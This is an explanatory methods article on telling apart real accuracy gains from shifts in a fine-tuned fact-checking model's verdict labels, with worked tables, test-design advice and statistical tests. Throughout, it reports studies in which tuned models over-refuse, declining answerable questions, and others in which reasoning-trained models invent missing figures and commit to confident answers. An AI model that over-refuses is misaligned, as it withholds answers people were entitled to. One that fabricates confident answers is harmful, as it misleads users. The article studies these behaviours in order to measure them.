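# Measuring whether fine-tuning changes a model's verdict labels without making its verdicts more correct

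## How verdicts can change without becoming more accurate

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it to one job, such as checking claims. For this job, the model reads a claim with some evidence and returns a verdict of supported, refuted or insufficient evidence. To find out whether fine-tuning helped, an evaluator runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same test items and compares the results. In an example with invented counts, the evidence supports 150 claims and refutes another 150.

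| Outcome on the 300 claims | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 180 | 174 |
| Wrong | 90 | 50 |
| "Insufficient evidence" | 30 | 76 |

After fine-tuning, the model's wrong verdicts nearly halved, falling by 40, but its correct verdicts also fell by 6. Its "insufficient evidence" verdicts rose by 46, the sum of the two decreases. This is a verdict shift, a change in how often a model uses each verdict on the same items. A verdict shift can happen with or without better judgement.

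### Committing, abstaining and hedging

A committed answer takes a position, so it can be right or wrong. This includes hedged answers such as "The claim is probably false", which express doubt but can still be marked. A non-committal answer, such as "insufficient evidence", "unknown" or "I don't know", takes no position, and it is an abstention if the question was one the model had to decide.

Coverage is the share of items on which the model commits. In the example it falls from 270 of 300 (90%) to 224 of 300 (74.7%). "Accuracy" can then mean two things. Accuracy over all items divides correct verdicts by all items, abstentions included, and it slips from 60% to 58%. Accuracy when committed divides correct committed answers by committed answers only, and it climbs from 66.7% to 77.7%. On claims that the evidence settles, a simple identity ties the figures together:

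accuracy over all items = coverage × accuracy when committed

Accuracy when committed can rise by 11 points while overall accuracy falls slightly, if coverage drops far enough. Reporting only the gain is accurate but leaves out the loss. Whether fewer errors justify the extra abstentions is a separate question that depends on how much harm an error does.

### The two roles of "insufficient evidence"

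The worked example also has 100 unanswerable items, which are claims that the evidence leaves open. Feng (2026) gives the rule for a similar task in *Decision Shifts, Lost Label Functionality, and an Inconclusive Grounding Audit*: a model should return "supported" or "refuted" only when the supplied evidence justifies that verdict, and "not enough info" otherwise. The correct verdict on these 100 items is therefore "insufficient evidence". The original model gives it 40 times and the fine-tuned model 64 times, a gain of 24 correct verdicts.

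The same two-word verdict counts as correct on an unanswerable item and as an abstention on an answerable one. Pooling all 400 items hides this difference: correct verdicts rise from 220 to 238 and accuracy from 55% to 59.5%, even though accuracy on the answerable claims fell. Whether pooled accuracy rises or falls depends on how many unanswerable items the evaluator included. With 20 of them instead of 100, and the same rates, the model would gain about five correct verdicts on the unanswerable items and lose six on the answerable ones. Training can also lead a model to give no other kind of verdict. In two of three training runs, a small fact-checking model that Feng trained on the outputs of larger ones labelled all 167 test claims "not enough info".

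Much of the research literature uses "abstention" or "refusal" for both roles. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention even more broadly, as any response that doesn't answer directly, including one that gives caveats or answers only part of the question. Some of these responses might be hedged but committed answers under the definitions above.

### Training that teaches a model to hold back

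The most direct cause of a verdict shift is training designed to produce one. An example is refusal-aware instruction tuning, which is meant to stop models from making up answers. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version. The original model first answers every question in a training set. Developers keep the right answer as the training target for questions the model got right, replace the target with "I don't know" for those it got wrong, and fine-tune the model on both groups together. No step shows the model the right answer to a question it got wrong.

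Ideally, the model would keep its right answers and drop only its wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues report that accuracy on TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, fell from 45.05% to 28.57% after tuning with the standard recipe. They call this over-refusal, meaning that the tuned model declines questions it could have answered correctly. Their own experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, show how much the damage varies. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

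| Test set (all figures in %) | Correct | Wrong | Coverage after tuning | Accuracy when committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 66.8 → 63.9 | 33.1 → 21.6 | 85.5 | 66.9 → 74.7 |
| TriviaQA | 66.8 → 45.4 | 33.2 → 13.2 | 58.6 | 66.8 → 77.5 |
| Natural Questions (search-engine queries) | 40.3 → 17.2 | 59.7 → 25.6 | 42.8 | 40.3 → 40.2 |

On MMLU, the trade-off between avoided errors and lost correct answers looks decent. On TriviaQA, accuracy when committed rises almost exactly as it does in the worked example, but the model loses slightly more correct answers than it avoids errors. The developers had tuned this model on TriviaQA, so the Natural Questions items came from outside its training collection. On those items, its errors more than halved, but its committed answers were no more reliable than before, so withholding 57% of its answers at random would have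 done as well.

Four out of five training targets in this set-up were "I don't know", which strongly favours that answer. A much weaker intervention also changes verdicts. When Zhu and colleagues added an instruction to reply "I don't know" where appropriate, without training the model further, correct answers on TriviaQA fell from 66.8% to 53.9% and wrong ones from 33.2% to 20.8%. A prompt teaches the model no facts, so verdicts can shift this much without new knowledge.

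Zhu and colleagues give two reasons why the tuned model declines questions it could answer. First, very similar questions can end up with opposite targets. A question about Chicago's O'Hare airport keeps its answer while the target for one about Chicago Rockford airport becomes "I don't know", and the model has trouble learning to tell them apart. Second, fine-tuning itself changes what the model can answer. In one trial on MMLU, the model improved on 69% of the questions it had mostly got wrong while it was training on other material, yet under the standard recipe their targets would have stayed at "I don't know". In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) add label noise as a third reason. A lucky guess enters the training set as a question the model can answer, and a correct but badly formatted answer enters as one it cannot.

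An and colleagues also ran a test closer to claim checking, in which the model received a passage containing the answer. Standard refusal-aware tuning cut wrong answers from 28.8% to 11.8% and correct ones from 71.2% to 61.0%, so the effect is not limited to questions answered from memory. In another experiment, they held the training set at 20,000 examples and varied how many kept their real answers. As that number rose, the model gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. They infer that this kind of tuning cannot remove both over-abstention and invented answers. The evidence covers only models of up to eight billion parameters, but it suggests that the mix of training targets largely determines how readily the model gives an answer.

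When An and colleagues discarded the ambiguous training examples, a Llama model's score on TriviaQA rose from 74.4 to 77.1. The score combines answering the questions the model can answer with declining those it cannot. This modest gain suggests that tuning can make a model better at choosing which questions to decline, as well as making it decline more of them.

### Training that makes a model commit more

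Verdicts can also shift the other way, from abstention to definite answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning with the instruction-tuned models they were built from, so architecture and earlier training were the same. Reasoning fine-tuning lowered abstention recall, the share of questions calling for a non-committal answer that get one, by 24% on average. Recall fell even in mathematics and science, where such training concentrates and where the reasoning models' accuracy rose. When a problem lacked a necessary figure, the models often invented one and solved the problem. Their written reasoning expressed doubt, but their final answers were still definite.

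A language model sorted the answers in that study, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. That agreement is imperfect, but the same model judged both members of each pair. A second comparison points to the training stage responsible. Kirichenko and colleagues used Tülu 3, a model series with a released checkpoint for each training stage. They found that training on good responses to imitate, and then on preferences, mostly raised abstention recall, except on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, lowered recall.

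*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) offers an explanation based on how this kind of training rewards answers. The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If every training problem has a solution, a guess that is right with probability *p* receives an average reward of *p*, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. The paper reports that standard reinforcement fine-tuning could cut refusal rates by more than 80%. On a set of unanswerable word problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 30% to 8%.

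As a remedy, they made 10% of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Let *u* be the model's estimate of the probability that a problem has no solution, and *p* the chance of a right answer if it has one. The average reward is (1 − *u*)*p* for answering and *u* for declining, so declining is better whenever *u* > (1 − *u*)*p*. After this training, the same Qwen model declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems, far more than it had before any reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on solvable mathematics fell by 0 to 7 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The remedy was less reliable elsewhere. A smaller mathematics model's rate of declining rose only from 0% to 4%.

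Shi and colleagues believe the models learned to recognise unsolvable problems. Their evidence is fairly good in mathematics, because a model that declined indiscriminately would have lost much more accuracy on the solvable sets. Their evidence outside mathematics is weaker. The Qwen model went from declining 9% of a set of unanswerable factual questions to declining 99%, but the study included no answerable factual questions for comparison, so the model may have stopped answering factual questions altogether.

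### Later results

Developers have since tried to build abstention into reinforcement learning from the start. *Abstain-R1* (2026) begins with worked responses to roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, to limit bias towards answering or abstaining. For unanswerable questions, the target response is to decline, then name the missing information or ask for it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) rewards accuracy, including appropriate abstention, and discourages redundant reasoning so that the model stops once it detects missing information. It reports that abstention improved. Reasoning training therefore need not weaken abstention, though much depends on which behaviour is rewarded.

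Fine-tuning a model to abstain on unanswerable questions can also make it decline answerable ones, as an independent test found. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) compares three models fine-tuned to abstain, including Abstain-R1, with the models they came from. The test used 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game *Minecraft*, and the unanswerable ones concerned features newer than the documents the models could consult. All three fine-tuned models declined more of the unanswerable questions but attempted fewer of the answerable ones. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, raised its rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3% but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and it refused some that other models answered correctly. Thakur and colleagues used forty configurations of other models to estimate the usual trade-off between abstaining correctly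 and attempting answerable questions. They concluded that fine-tuning had moved the three models "along the trade-off frontier rather than beyond it". The large improvement in correct abstention was therefore mostly a change in willingness to answer, although a test of three small models on one subject cannot rule out better results elsewhere.

In the same study, the effect of reasoning varied with the model and with whether documents were supplied. Thirteen of the models let the user switch extended reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Without documents, switching reasoning on significantly lowered correct abstention in eight of the thirteen and raised it in none. With documents, the average effect was close to zero because some models improved and others got worse. A claim checker normally works from supplied evidence, so it isn't safe to assume that reasoning will either raise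 or lower its rate of correct abstention.

### Three explanations for the same totals

In the worked example, "insufficient evidence" became more common on answerable and unanswerable items alike. At least three different changes could lie behind that.

The fine-tuned model may have better judgement than the original. It may tell more reliably whether the evidence settles a claim, or whether the evidence supports or refutes it.

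Or the model may weigh the evidence as before but apply a stricter threshold, requiring more evidence before it commits to a verdict. Wrong verdicts tend to rest on weaker evidence than right ones, so a stricter threshold removes more errors than correct answers. Accuracy when committed then rises even though the model is no better at telling one kind of claim from another. The rise from 66.7% to 77.7% therefore doesn't show whether the model got better at telling them apart.

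Training may also tie "insufficient evidence" to a topic or a style of question, so that the model returns it even on claims where it would reliably pick the right verdict if "supported" and "refuted" were the only options. A stricter threshold also suppresses some correct verdicts, but mainly those the model reaches less reliably. One fine-tuned model can show all of these changes at once, on different claims, and the totals would be consistent with any mixture of them.

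## Preparing the test and sorting the answers

Before weighing these explanations, an evaluator has to make sure that the shift comes from fine-tuning. A different prompt, a longer set of passages, a tighter limit on output length or different rules for reading free-text answers can change the verdicts even when the model stays the same. It's best to settle these before running either model, because people who choose rules after seeing the results tend to choose the ones that suit them.

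### Choosing the items

A model that always returns "insufficient evidence" gets a perfect score on a test made up only of unanswerable claims. A test made up only of answerable claims never rewards abstaining, so it favours a model that always guesses. On either test, a change in how often the model abstains looks like progress if it is in the favoured direction.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, avoid this by using pairs of tasks to test agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Each of the 263 pairs contains one task that the agent should carry out and a near-copy that it should not, because of a single change such as a missing detail in the instruction. The agent passes a pair only if it carries out the first and holds back on the second, so always acting and always refusing both score zero. An agent that acted at random with probability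 *q* on every task would pass a pair with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 25%. The best of the 17 models they tested passed 59.5% of the pairs.

The same design suits claim checking. The evaluator copies a claim and its evidence, then removes from the copy the part that decides the verdict. The correct label is "supported" or "refuted" for the full version and "insufficient evidence" for the copy. The 100 unanswerable claims in the worked example could be such copies. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of their unanswerable questions similarly, by keeping each mathematics or science problem and adding a version without the text before the final question.

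In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. They gave each claim a fixed packet of passages that mixed the evidence attached to it with passages written for other claims. In a second condition they left out the relevant evidence, and their systems still reached a definite verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Pavlíček and colleagues don't treat all of those verdicts as plain errors, since a model may have learned the answer from its training data. The verdicts are errors for a claim checker that must rely on the supplied evidence, but only if the prompt states that rule.

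A claim may still be answerable after a passage is removed, because the remaining passages imply the verdict or the claim is common knowledge. Kirichenko and colleagues dropped a version of Natural Questions from their collection after finding that many of its supposedly unanswerable queries made sense and had answers without the context. Somebody therefore has to read the copies. For the *Minecraft* test, Thakur and colleagues had a separate language model check every unanswerable question against the older documents. They then read all of those questions themselves and replaced 21 malformed ones.

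The copies should also look like the originals. If every unanswerable claim has less evidence, a model can do well by noticing length. A passage on the same subject that doesn't settle the claim is better filler than a blank or unrelated text, and it makes the test harder. Thakur and colleagues opened each question with a short scene based on the older documents, and these scenes tended to bring up familiar pages that didn't contain the answer. When they removed the scenes, average correct abstention across ten models rose from 50.9% to 57.4%.

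Wording can also reveal the answer. Thakur and colleagues generated both kinds of question with the same procedure and discarded any that contained words such as "new" or "recently". They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two kinds by their words alone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, it scored 0.80 with words that appear in page titles, such as the names of game items, and 0.57 with those words removed. Some of this difference in wording is unavoidable in a test about new items, but a claim-checking test made from paired copies can avoid it because the claim is identical in both.

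The answerable claims need to be split evenly between supported and refuted. With 150 of each, a model that always returned "refuted" would be right half the time, so the original model's 60% is only 10 percentage points better than a constant answer. In an earlier experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, the model acting as judge was right on fewer claims than a constant answer would have been. The evaluator should also keep every version of a claim out of the fine-tuning data. Otherwise the fine-tuned model may learn the verdict on the full version and repeat it on the copy.

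### Keeping the conditions the same

The original and fine-tuned models need the same prompt, permitted labels, evidence, decoding settings (the rules for choosing each next word) and output length limit. The original must be the exact model from which fine-tuning started, because even models from the same family can perform differently on the same evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues compared two sizes of one model on identical evidence, and the smaller was right on 186 of the 300 claims while the larger was right on 156. The larger model declined to decide far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide.

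Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, show how much verdicts can change with the procedure. They ran 500 AVeriTeC claims through two systems built on 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. One system received only the claim, wrote its own questions and answers about it, and gave a verdict. The other searched a store of documents, generated questions for the sentences it found, and judged the claim on those.

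| Verdict on the 500 claims | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 99 | 142 |
| Refuted | 133 | 334 |
| Not Enough Evidence | 235 | 12 |
| Conflicting Evidence | 33 | 12 |

The two systems gave the same verdict on only 31.2% of the claims. They differ in both evidence and procedure, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of either, and the counts don't show which system was right more often. An evaluator who tested the original model with one setup and the fine-tuned model with the other would see the number of "Not Enough Evidence" verdicts change by 223, and could easily attribute the change to training.

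The simplest protection is to collect the evidence once, save it and give both models the same passages in the same order. Adding passages can itself change the results. When Thakur and colleagues raised the number of retrieved passages from five to ten, the average rate of correct abstention across 11 models fell from 56.8% to 51.7%. If the fine-tuned model will write its own search queries in use, the evaluator can also test the whole system, but in a separate experiment.

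Prompts matter at least as much. Thakur and colleagues gave six open models a prompt from another benchmark that told them to answer only from the supplied passage. With the same weights, the models declined to answer 33% to 78% of the answerable questions, depending on the model and its settings, compared with 5% to 19% under the usual prompt, which also allowed answers from memory. Many of the extra refusals followed the instruction, since the supplied passage was the one the question was based on in only 46% of cases.

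If the fine-tuned model learned its task with a special template, testing it with another prompt may handicap it, but using the template for that model alone mixes the effects of training and prompt. Running both models under both prompts is safer, and gives four sets of results instead of two. A template can change results even without fine-tuning. In tests by Thakur and colleagues, the original Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's correct abstention rose from 35.7% to 75.7% when it was given the template of Abstain-R1, a model fine-tuned from it. The list of labels needs the same care, because offering "unknown" can change how often a model takes a position.

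Results vary between runs even when the settings are identical. Thakur and colleagues reran twelve model configurations, and the rate of correct abstention changed by 0.6 to 5.7 percentage points. Pavlíček and colleagues gave a model the same claims five times, changing only the order of the passages, to see how much its verdicts varied. An evaluator should do this with both models. A verdict shift no larger than the difference between two runs of the same model doesn't need an explanation.

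The limit on output length mostly affects models that write out their reasoning first. Kirichenko and colleagues tested one such model with limits ranging from 512 to 4,096 tokens (word fragments). Higher limits raised its accuracy but did not improve its abstention on one set of mathematics problems and worsened it on another. A model can also reach the limit before giving a verdict. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, this happened to only 1.9% of all answers in the *Minecraft* tests. Yet Thakur and colleagues had to leave out 171 of the 300 unanswerable questions when they compared one model, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, with its reasoning on and off and no documents supplied, because at least one of the two answers was unfinished. The results should therefore give the number of unfinished answers for each model separately. If the number is high for either model, both should be run again with a higher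 limit.

### Adding controls

With matching conditions, we can attribute a shift to fine-tuning, but we can't tell which part of the fine-tuning caused it or whether a change requiring fewer resources would have done the same.

One useful control is the original model with a prompt that encourages caution, such as an instruction to answer "insufficient evidence" unless the passages settle the claim. Kirichenko and colleagues tried a standing instruction that described when a model should not answer. It raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without much reducing the share of abstentions that were appropriate. If a sentence in the prompt reproduces most of the verdict shift, fine-tuning may have achieved little more than an instruction could have. The evaluator should write and adjust this prompt on separate claims, and should try to make it work well, because a badly written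 prompt makes the fine-tuned model look better by comparison.

When the main recipe trains the model on long explanations written by a larger model, or adds a reward for abstaining, another useful control is a model fine-tuned only on the correct verdicts. It starts from the same original model and trains on the same claims for the same number of steps, so it gets the same exposure to the subject, the format and the proportion of "insufficient evidence" verdicts. If its verdicts shift as much as the main model's, the explanations or the reward are unlikely to be the cause. The proportions have to match because An and colleagues found that the mix of training targets strongly affects how readily a model answers.

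The evaluator should run each kind of fine-tuning at least three times, and preferably five, with different seeds, the numbers that fix random choices such as the order of the training examples. A single run could be misleading, since Feng's small model labelled every claim "not enough info" in two of three training runs. The evaluator should report each run separately, because an average of two runs like those and one normal run wouldn't reflect the result of any of them.

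### Sorting free-text answers

When a model has to end with a label from a fixed list, software can read the verdict directly, but free-text answers need to be sorted into categories. In the table below, the claim is "The city's 2023 audit found that bus fares had fallen by 12%", and the evidence refutes it.

| Category | Rule | Example of a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Takes the position that matches the reference verdict | "Refuted. The audit reports a 3% rise." |
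| Wrong | Takes a different position | "Supported. Fares fell by 12%." |
| Hedged but committed | Expresses doubt but favours one position | "This is probably false, though one table is unclear." |
| Abstention | Takes no position, because evidence or knowledge is lacking | "These pages don't give the fares, so I can't tell." |
| Denial of the premise | States that something the claim takes for granted doesn't exist or never happened | "The city did not publish an audit in 2023." |
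| Refusal on policy grounds | Declines because of the subject or possible harm | "I can't comment on claims about public bodies." |
| No readable verdict | Is empty, unfinished or contradictory | The reply stops halfway through a comparison of two tables |

Hedged answers count as right or wrong in the main counts, like other committed answers. They also carry a separate tag, which shows whether fine-tuning changed the model's tone. Most replies clearly fit one category. Disputes arise at the boundaries between categories, so each boundary needs a written rule.

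A hedged reply counts as a verdict if a marker could grade it without guessing which side it takes. Otherwise it is an abstention. "Probably false" is therefore a verdict, while "It could be either, though figures like this are often exaggerated" is an abstention. A reply that reports missing information and then offers a best guess is also a verdict. Thakur and colleagues count such replies as answers too. In one example from their instructions, the reply says the documents don't mention a certain pie, then estimates its effect from similar foods. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention more broadly. Their definition may suit a study of how models express uncertainty, but it fits poorly here because fine-tuning can add caveats without changing any verdicts.

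**Abstention or denial.** "I can't tell whether the city published an audit" is an abstention because it expresses doubt. "The city did not publish an audit" is a denial because it asserts something, even if it follows a sentence such as "The evidence does not contain the answer". "The audit found no fall in fares" is an ordinary committed answer because it presupposes that the audit is real and contradicts only the claim's description of it.

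Sometimes a model's explanation suggests a different verdict from its final label. The answer should then be sorted by the label. Bakke and Heggelund quote a reply about a claim that Sean Connery had refused, in a letter to Steve Jobs, to appear in an Apple commercial. The explanation suggested an unsubstantiated rumour or false information, but the label was "Not Enough Evidence", so the reply counts as an abstention. By the same rule, "Refuted: the city published no audit in 2023" counts as a committed verdict, with a note that it contains a denial.

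**Abstention or policy refusal.** The model's stated reason determines which label applies. A refusal that mentions neither evidence nor knowledge counts as a policy refusal. When Bakke and Heggelund asked Llama 3.1 to write passages supporting each of 500 claims, it refused at least once for 94 of them. Asked to support the claim that 5G causes COVID-19, it replied, "I can't assist you with that request." For each of the other three prompts, which asked for refuting passages, balanced passages or the system's usual kind, refusals affected between two and five claims. But Bakke and Heggelund counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I am unable to", and one of their examples begins "I am unable to verify the claim", which sounds at least as much like missing evidence as like policy. A phrase search can therefore find possible policy refusals, but it can't establish the reason for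 them.

**Refusal or no readable verdict.** A complete reply that declines to give a verdict is a refusal or an abstention. An unfinished reply has no readable verdict, even if its last words express doubt. If a reply gives two conflicting verdicts, the later one counts when the model clearly corrects itself, as in "Supported. No, the second table shows a rise: refuted." Otherwise, the reply has no readable verdict.

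The sorter should see only the final reply, without any preliminary reasoning. When Kirichenko and colleagues included the reasoning, the sorter found more expressions of uncertainty, but more of the abstentions it reported were inappropriate.

### What counts as an abstention

Thakur and colleagues counted premise denials separately from abstentions, then repeated their analysis with the two combined. The unanswerable questions were about features newer than the documents, so the documents could not support a model's denial that such a feature existed. The table compares the results of the two analyses.

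| Result on unanswerable questions | Denials kept separate | Denials counted as abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Average abstention rate without documents | 17.1% | 49.5% |
| Average abstention rate with documents | 56.4% | 70.2% |
| Average effect of switching reasoning on, without documents | −14 points | +1.9 points |
| Command A, with documents | 69.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5 models, with documents | 35.1% | 73.9% |

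Supplying documents still helped under the looser rule, but reasoning no longer appeared harmful. Without documents, switching reasoning on had turned 372 abstentions into denials and only 51 denials into abstentions, so much of the apparent loss came from answers moving between these two categories. Newer models also seemed to abstain more under the looser rule, a pattern the stricter rule had not shown, because newer model families issued more denials.

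Fine-tuning could shift a model from denying that a report exists to saying it can't find one, or the reverse. If training replaced "there is no such report" with "I can't find such a report", a strict count would show a rise in abstention and a combined count would show no change. The evaluator should keep the categories separate in the data and calculate the main result both ways, because the right count depends on the purpose. For example, a reader who only wants to know how often the model avoids inventing an answer may prefer the combined count.

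### Checking the automatic sorter

Sorting thousands of replies by hand is slow, so evaluators usually use another language model, with the rules and some borderline examples in its prompt. Thakur and colleagues used Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open model from Google, to sort replies into abstentions, denials and answers. Three people then independently labelled 70 replies without seeing which model had written them or how Gemma had labelled them. Gemma's label matched the majority label on 96% of these replies.

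That is a good result, but with only 70 replies, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 88% to 99%. Thakur and colleagues also drew the replies in equal numbers from the sorter's three labels, which checks the rarer categories properly but means that the 96% doesn't describe the natural mix of replies. Most disagreements involved a stock abstention sentence followed by a denial. The people found the task hard too. Their average Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.57 with one another and 0.74 with the sorter. All 70 replies were to unanswerable questions, so the check gives no direct evidence of how well the sorter recognises abstentions on answerable questions, where abstentions lower coverage.

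Sorters with the same accuracy can miscount by different amounts. Kirichenko and colleagues compared three possible sorters, including two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, that both agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The smaller model caught 83% of the abstentions, and 86% of the replies it labelled as abstentions were abstentions. For the larger model, the figures were 75% and 94%. The smaller model would therefore report about 97 abstentions for every 100 real ones, and the larger about 80.

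Fine-tuning changes a model's phrasing, so errors may not cancel even when the same sorter is used for both models. Suppose both models abstain on 80 of 300 answerable claims. The fine-tuned model always uses a stock sentence from its training data, and the sorter recognizes 76 of its abstentions. The original model declines in many different ways, and the sorter recognizes only 60. The evaluator would then wrongly report that the fine-tuned model abstained 16 more times. Kirichenko and colleagues checked their sorter on replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, but neither model belonged to the pairs they used to measure the effect of reasoning training, so their check can't show whether the sorter was equally accurate on both models in each pair.

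A better check draws replies from both models, from answerable and unanswerable items, and from every label the sorter uses. The evaluator shuffles the replies and removes the models' names, and at least two people apply the written rules without seeing the sorter's labels. A stock sentence may still reveal which replies came from the fine-tuned model, but the readers needn't know which model is supposed to be better. The evaluator then calculates agreement separately for each model. With about 200 randomly drawn replies per model, an agreement rate of 95% would have a margin of error of roughly three points.

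The sorter shouldn't see the right answer. Kirichenko and colleagues gave their sorter a label showing whether each question called for abstention, and warned it that the label might be unreliable. A sorter with that information may lean towards finding an abstention wherever one would be appropriate. Marking answers as right or wrong requires the reference verdict, so it should be a separate step.

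The evaluator can also use the human labels to correct the counts. For each model, the evaluator multiplies the number of replies under each sorter label by the share that the readers call abstentions, then adds the results. In the example above, the sorter labels 60 of the original model's replies as abstentions and 240 as something else. If the readers confirm all the abstentions they sample but also call one in twelve of the other replies an abstention, the corrected count is 60 + 240/12 = 80.

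A small sample makes the correction imprecise. Five missed abstentions in a sample of 60 would give that figure of one in twelve, but the true number missed among the 240 could be anywhere from about 9 to 43. With 400 items and two models, as in the worked example, it may be simpler for people to read all 800 replies.

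## Comparing the two models item by item

Totals can stay almost the same while the items behind them change a lot. The manual entry for *symmetry*, a command in the statistics program Stata, uses a survey that asked 344 people, before and after the Iran-Contra affair became public, whether they agreed with President Reagan's handling of foreign affairs. The number who were unsure went from 83 to 79, but only 10 people were unsure both times. Totals can hide differences between two models in the same way, so after sorting the answers, the evaluator should compare the original and fine-tuned models' answers on each item.

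### The transition table

A transition table has a row for each outcome of the original model and a column for each outcome of the fine-tuned model. This one covers the 300 answerable claims in the worked example.

| Original model (rows), fine-tuned model (columns) | Correct | Wrong | "Insufficient evidence" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 160 | 5 | 15 | 180 |
| Wrong | 8 | 42 | 40 | 90 |
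| "Insufficient evidence" | 6 | 3 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 174 | 50 | 76 | 300 |

Of the 223 claims on the diagonal, both models judged 160 correctly, judged 42 incorrectly and left 21 open. An answerable claim has only one wrong definite verdict, so both models gave the same wrong verdict on each of those 42.

The verdicts on the other 77 claims changed. The fine-tuned model lost 20 correct verdicts, of which 5 became errors and 15 became "insufficient evidence". It gained 14 correct verdicts, 8 on claims the original model got wrong and 6 on claims the original left open. It also made 3 errors on claims the original had left open. By far the largest change was in the remaining 40 claims, where errors became "insufficient evidence" rather than correct verdicts.

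Accuracy over all items falls from 60.0% to 58.0% because 20 items went from correct to not correct and only 14 went the other way. Coverage falls from 270 claims to 224 because the fine-tuned model withheld 55 verdicts that the original model gave, and gave 9 that the original withheld.

Accuracy when committed nevertheless rises from 66.7% to 77.7%, and ten of those eleven points come from replacing 55 verdicts with "insufficient evidence". If that were the only change, 165 of the remaining 215 verdicts would be correct, or 76.7%, without any new correct answers. On those 215 claims, the fine-tuned model also corrected 8 errors and made 5 new ones, which raises the figure to 78.1%. The 9 newly given verdicts, 6 of them right, lower it to 77.7%. In general, accuracy when committed rises whenever the withheld answers were right less often than the ones that remain.

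### Which answers the model withholds

Even a model that withholds answers at random avoids some errors, so the 40 avoided errors need to be compared with a random baseline. If a model gave *M* committed answers, *C* of them correct, and then withheld *w* of them at random, it would withhold *w* × *C*/*M* correct answers on average. In the example, that is 55 × 180/270, or about 37 correct verdicts, along with about 18 wrong ones.

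| The 55 newly withheld verdicts | Had been correct | Had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 15 | 40 |
| Expected from random withholding | 37 | 18 |

About 95% of random draws would include between 31 and 43 correct verdicts, so 15 is far outside the range expected by chance. The fine-tuned model abstained on 44% of the items the original model got wrong and only 8% of those it got right, so its new abstentions are selective. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues on Natural Questions, abstaining at random would have done as well as the model's new abstentions.

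Selectivity means that whatever triggers the new abstentions is related to being wrong. Fine-tuning may not have created that relation, because a stricter threshold alone could produce the same pattern. Comparing the models at equal coverage distinguishes these two explanations.

A model can also appear to withhold verdicts selectively when it is only following a crude rule about topics. Suppose 50 of the claims cite statistical tables, the original model got 36 of them wrong, and training taught the model to return "insufficient evidence" whenever it meets a table. It would withhold 36 wrong verdicts and 14 correct ones, which looks very good compared with the overall baseline. But within those 50 claims, random withholding would give the same split, because the model withheld every verdict. The evaluator can detect this by repeating the calculation within each topic, if each topic has enough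 claims.

### Testing the changes

McNemar's test checks whether moves in one direction outnumber moves in the other by more than chance would explain. It ignores the items that didn't move. With *b* items lost and *c* gained, the usual statistic is

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

For correctness, this is (20 − 14)²/34 = 1.06. The corresponding p-value is 0.30, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven if each moved item were equally likely to go either way. The exact version of the test treats the 34 items as coin tosses and doubles the probability of the smaller count or fewer:

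p = 2 × [sum of C(*b* + *c*, *i*) for *i* from 0 to the smaller of *b* and *c*] / 2^(*b* + *c*)

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items out of *n*. This gives 0.39. A third version, called mid-p, subtracts the probability of the exact split observed and gives 0.31. None of the three comes near the usual cut-off of 0.05.

The choice of version occasionally matters. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated how often each version would raise a false alarm in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The exact test was too cautious, averaging a 2% false-alarm rate when 5% was allowed. The simple formula exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, though never by much, and mid-p never exceeded it. They recommend mid-p and advise against the exact test. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared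 two models on a real leaderboard and got p = 0.049 with the simple formula and 0.054 with the exact test. The evaluator should pick a version before seeing the results.

The balance between errors fixed and correct answers broken matters more to the significance test than the total number of items. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test with 20 invented items, on which a new method fixes 8 errors and breaks 1 correct answer. The exact p-value is 0.04, although only nine items changed.

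McNemar's test can also compare how often the two models use a particular verdict. In the example, 55 answerable claims moved into "insufficient evidence" and 9 moved out. The statistic is (55 − 9)²/64 = 33.1, and the exact p-value is about four in a billion. Sampling chance therefore can't plausibly explain the shift in verdicts, but it could easily explain the change in how many are correct.

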